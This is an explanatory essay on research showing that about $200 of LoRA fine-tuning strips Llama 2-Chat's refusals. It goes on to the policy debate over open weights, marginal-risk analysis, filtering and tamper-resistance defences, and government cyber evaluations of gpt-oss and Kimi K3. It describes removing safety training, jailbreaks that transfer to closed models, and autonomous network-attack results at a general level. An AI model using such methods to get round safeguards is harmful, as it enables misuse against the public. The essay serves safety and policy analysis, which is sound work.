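*The Safety Gap Toolkit* comes closer to measuring danger. It multiplies the share of hazardous requests a model complies with by its accuracy on hazardous knowledge, and calls the product "effective dangerous capabilities". If retraining left Llama's accuracy unchanged, the rise in compliance on RefusalBench from 39 prompts to 778 would increase this product about twentyfold. But the model would have no new knowledge, and if it had little useful knowledge to begin with, complying twenty times as often might not matter. Testing this would require comparing people who attempt a task using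 the retrained model with people who have only a search engine. Lermen's group ran no such comparison and acknowledges "considerable uncertainty" about the risks from the models of the time.

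## The argument about releasing weights, and the replies

Lermen and colleagues used their results to argue about what developers should do with the weights of powerful models. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training.
2. A developer can't take published weights back.
3. Future models will be able to do much more harm than Llama 2.
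4. A developer that can't limit what its model does must therefore limit who gets it.

The experiments support the claim that safety training can be removed cheaply, and hardly anyone disputes that releasing weights is permanent. Together these points mean that an open-weight model's safeguards would have to survive every removal method that anyone later invents. The paper's claim about future models, however, is a forecast.

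The authors drew a stronger conclusion on the forum than in the paper. In their forum announcement, they urged Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models and predicted that future releases would do more harm than good. They added that if fine-tuning could remove the controls from a model capable of defeating all of humanity, publishing that model would all but guarantee a catastrophe. In both versions of the paper, they only asked developers to evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model, which would still allow a developer who found little danger to publish.

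The paper's recommendation follows almost directly from the experiments. If $200 of fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, testing the model as released reveals little about what people will be able to do with it. The forum's conclusion also depends on the forecast being right and the harm outweighing the benefits of open weights, and no experiment on Llama 2 could establish either.

The authors granted that those benefits are significant. They gave most weight to research that requires access to a model's internals, such as work on how language models represent space and time. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list more benefits in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later, when a closed developer might have retired the model.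 Users can also decide for themselves what a model should refuse. One group needed a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their abuse. Such work depends on the freedom to change a model's behaviour, which Lermen and his co-authors used to undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training.

### What attackers already have

Llama 2's base weights and the uncensored chatbots that other people had built from them were already public, so retraining the chat version may have added little. Lermen and colleagues acknowledged this, and in the forum announcement they cited it as a reason to think a leak of their models would do limited harm. But it doesn't help justify Meta's decision, since Meta published the base weights in the same release. The fine-tuning result matters most for a developer that publishes only a chat model and relies on its refusals.

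Closed models aren't secure either. Qi's group removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and jailbreaks work on closed chatbots. One commenter on the forum announcement asked whether retraining a model was much more useful to a criminal than giving a closed chatbot an innocent pretext for writing malicious code. Lermen replied that some requests are hard to disguise and that smarter models would probably recognize the pretext. He expected developers to make chat interfaces much harder to trick, whereas anyone could still retrain an open model quickly.

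The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) came to a similar view in its July 2024 report on open weights. In the chapter *Public Safety*, NTIA points out that a closed developer can screen what users send to the model and mix safety examples into customers' fine-tuning data. Neither measure works reliably once the weights are public. Open weights can also expose closed models to attack. NTIA notes that a jailbreak found on Llama 2 also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

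A different objection is that chatbots only repeat what people can find elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly made it to US senators at a forum on AI on 13 September 2023. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the meeting that his engineers had got Llama 2 to give a detailed guide to making anthrax as a weapon. Two senators who were present told reporters that Zuckerberg answered that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris disagreed, saying that no such guides came up there and that Llama 2's was more detailed than anything they would contain.

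It isn't known whether Llama 2's instructions were accurate. There was reason to doubt it, since the head of Anthropic, whose models were considerably better than Llama 2, had recently said that AI tools could fill in only some of the missing steps in making biological weapons, and not reliably. Still, even if all the information is online, a chatbot might help someone find it, put it together and work out which sources to trust.

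The best early evidence favoured Zuckerberg. Two studies from early 2024, by the research organisation RAND and by OpenAI, found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues cite both studies. Lermen and colleagues also cite them in their revised paper and concede that the scope for misusing the models of the time was limited.

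### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues developed these objections into a general method. They accept that users can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall its weights. They argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to what closed models and older technology already allow. To estimate it, a researcher first specifies the threat, including the attackers and their resources. The next steps are to establish how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences work, look for evidence that open models increase the harm, and assess how easily defences could adapt. Finally, the researcher states the assumptions and uncertainties.

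They applied this test to seven studies of the dangers of open models, each covering a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that open models increase the risk. The Llama paper wasn't among the seven, but it would also have been incomplete. It shows how an attacker can get past one safeguard, but doesn't measure how much harm people were already doing by other means or how well existing defences would cope.

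Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which had already hurt victims. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and then share it with others who have no technical skill. The ability to remove safeguards adds to the harm in this case, because closed image generators can enforce rules against such images, while users of open ones easily get around them.

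Some of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but they openly acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits. It also can't account for dangers nobody has thought of, which is a serious gap when a release is permanent. Their conclusion about software vulnerabilities assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024.

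### What the US government did with the result

The result reached US policymakers through the companion study of the 13B model. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cited that study for the claim that removing Llama 2-Chat's safety features costs less than $200. The agency agreed that direct access to weights makes safeguards easier to remove and that a release can't feasibly be reversed. But it also found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and it called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear.

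NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting or promoting them. The agency recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It wanted the government to collect evidence, be ready to act on it, and keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. This position is closer to the paper's recommendation than to the forum announcement's, although Lermen and colleagues wanted the developer to do the testing before release.

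In August 2026 the White House presented technology companies with a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. It exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cites people familiar with the plan in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) and reports that companies are to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models are exempt at first but could face review if their capabilities jump. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered.

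The exemption is nearly the opposite of what the paper recommended. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can't do the same for weights it has released, so testing before release matters more for an open model. One could defend the exemption by arguing that open models are less capable and that testing the best closed models gives enough warning of what open ones will soon be able to do, but this works only if somebody acts on the warning. A government can do little about the weights themselves after release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

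### Can safeguards survive fine-tuning?

The argument would be much weaker if developers could make models tamper-resistant, meaning that fine-tuning doesn't remove their safeguards. Lermen and colleagues discussed several early proposals, including "self-destructing" models that are hard to adapt to harmful tasks, but doubted that this one would work for a general language model. They knew of no technique that could provably remove a dangerous ability without damaging the rest of the model. They suggested a more modest goal, a guarantee that a model would withstand LoRA up to a certain rank, but an attacker could still use a higher rank or train all the weights.

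They were also sceptical of filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data, because much of the knowledge that helps attackers also has legitimate uses. The best evidence for filtering came in August 2025 from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without text about dangerous biology. Filtering didn't harm the models' other abilities, and they resisted further training on as much as 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier protections could withstand. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with a search tool might get around the filter.

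This is consistent with the Llama result. A filtered model never acquires the knowledge, so a small amount of fine-tuning can't bring it back. An attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which takes more data and expertise. Teaching a model a missing subject is still possible, though. NTIA quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, an open model for biology. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

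Filtering also has to be thorough. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests.

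Other defences have mostly failed, according to *TamperBench*, a set of tests for tamper resistance published in February 2026. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts from many countries, said that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that developers cannot recall open-weight models. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone with the weights. So nearly three years after the Llama paper, its claim about safety training still holds. But developers may now have another way to limit some behaviour, at least where the danger depends on specialised knowledge that they can leave out of the model.

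### Have open models become dangerous?

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI did the kind of evaluation that Lermen and colleagues had asked for. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so the test was far more demanding than one using $200 of LoRA training.

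Such a test is necessary because evaluating only the released model can miss what it is able to do. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the version that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than the human experts.

On most biology tests, though, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered unable to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It did about as well as o3 on another set of tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, and worse than o3 at hacking. Existing open models came close to the fine-tuned model on many of the biology tests. OpenAI concluded that the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss was small, and published the weights.

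OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but it published reasons to doubt its estimates. It had not fine-tuned the competing open models in the same way, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But its training data were limited, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than it did. The study offers support to both sides of the argument about releasing weights. It shows that a developer can take fine-tuning seriously and still reasonably decide to publish, which weakens the case for a general rule against release. It also shows that the decision depended on how capable the model was rather than on its refusals, which OpenAI had removed almost completely.

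Wallace and colleagues also point to a weakness in the marginal-risk approach. If developers compare each new model only with those already available, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release looking alarming. For example, if each model is 5% more capable than the last, capability roughly doubles after fifteen releases ($1.05^{15} \approx 2.08$). They therefore recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

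By 2026 the steps had added up to a good deal in hacking. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with leading closed American models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards switched off, and with GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking as of June:

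| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts in which the model gained full control of the target, in 41 tasks based on real software flaws | not given | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes estimate that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. They concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers made sure there was a way through, so a real company would be harder to attack.

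Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Nobody needed to undo its safety training, so the Llama result hardly matters for this model. But the assessment supports the forecast that open models would become more dangerous. It also shows how much the answer to the marginal-risk question depends on what the model is compared with. Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models but clearly ahead of the best open one, and unlike the closed models it would be available to people whom no company could monitor or cut off. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed reported. The institutes had evaluated the model before then, but the evaluation came with no decision about whether to release it.

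AISI also estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and that the open models it tested in mid-2026 trailed by 4 to 7 months. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the most recent jumps in closed models' abilities. Still, the estimate weakens the case for asking a single company to stop publishing weights, as the forum announcement asked Meta to do. If others keep publishing, one company's restraint may delay wide access to a given ability by only a few months. Those months have some value, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good open model.

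Moonshot has since tried to make its models less capable at hacking while still publishing the weights. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without cyber-related data, and planned to release the weights by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It kept its general coding skills, which are also useful for hacking, and still did better than the model it replaced.
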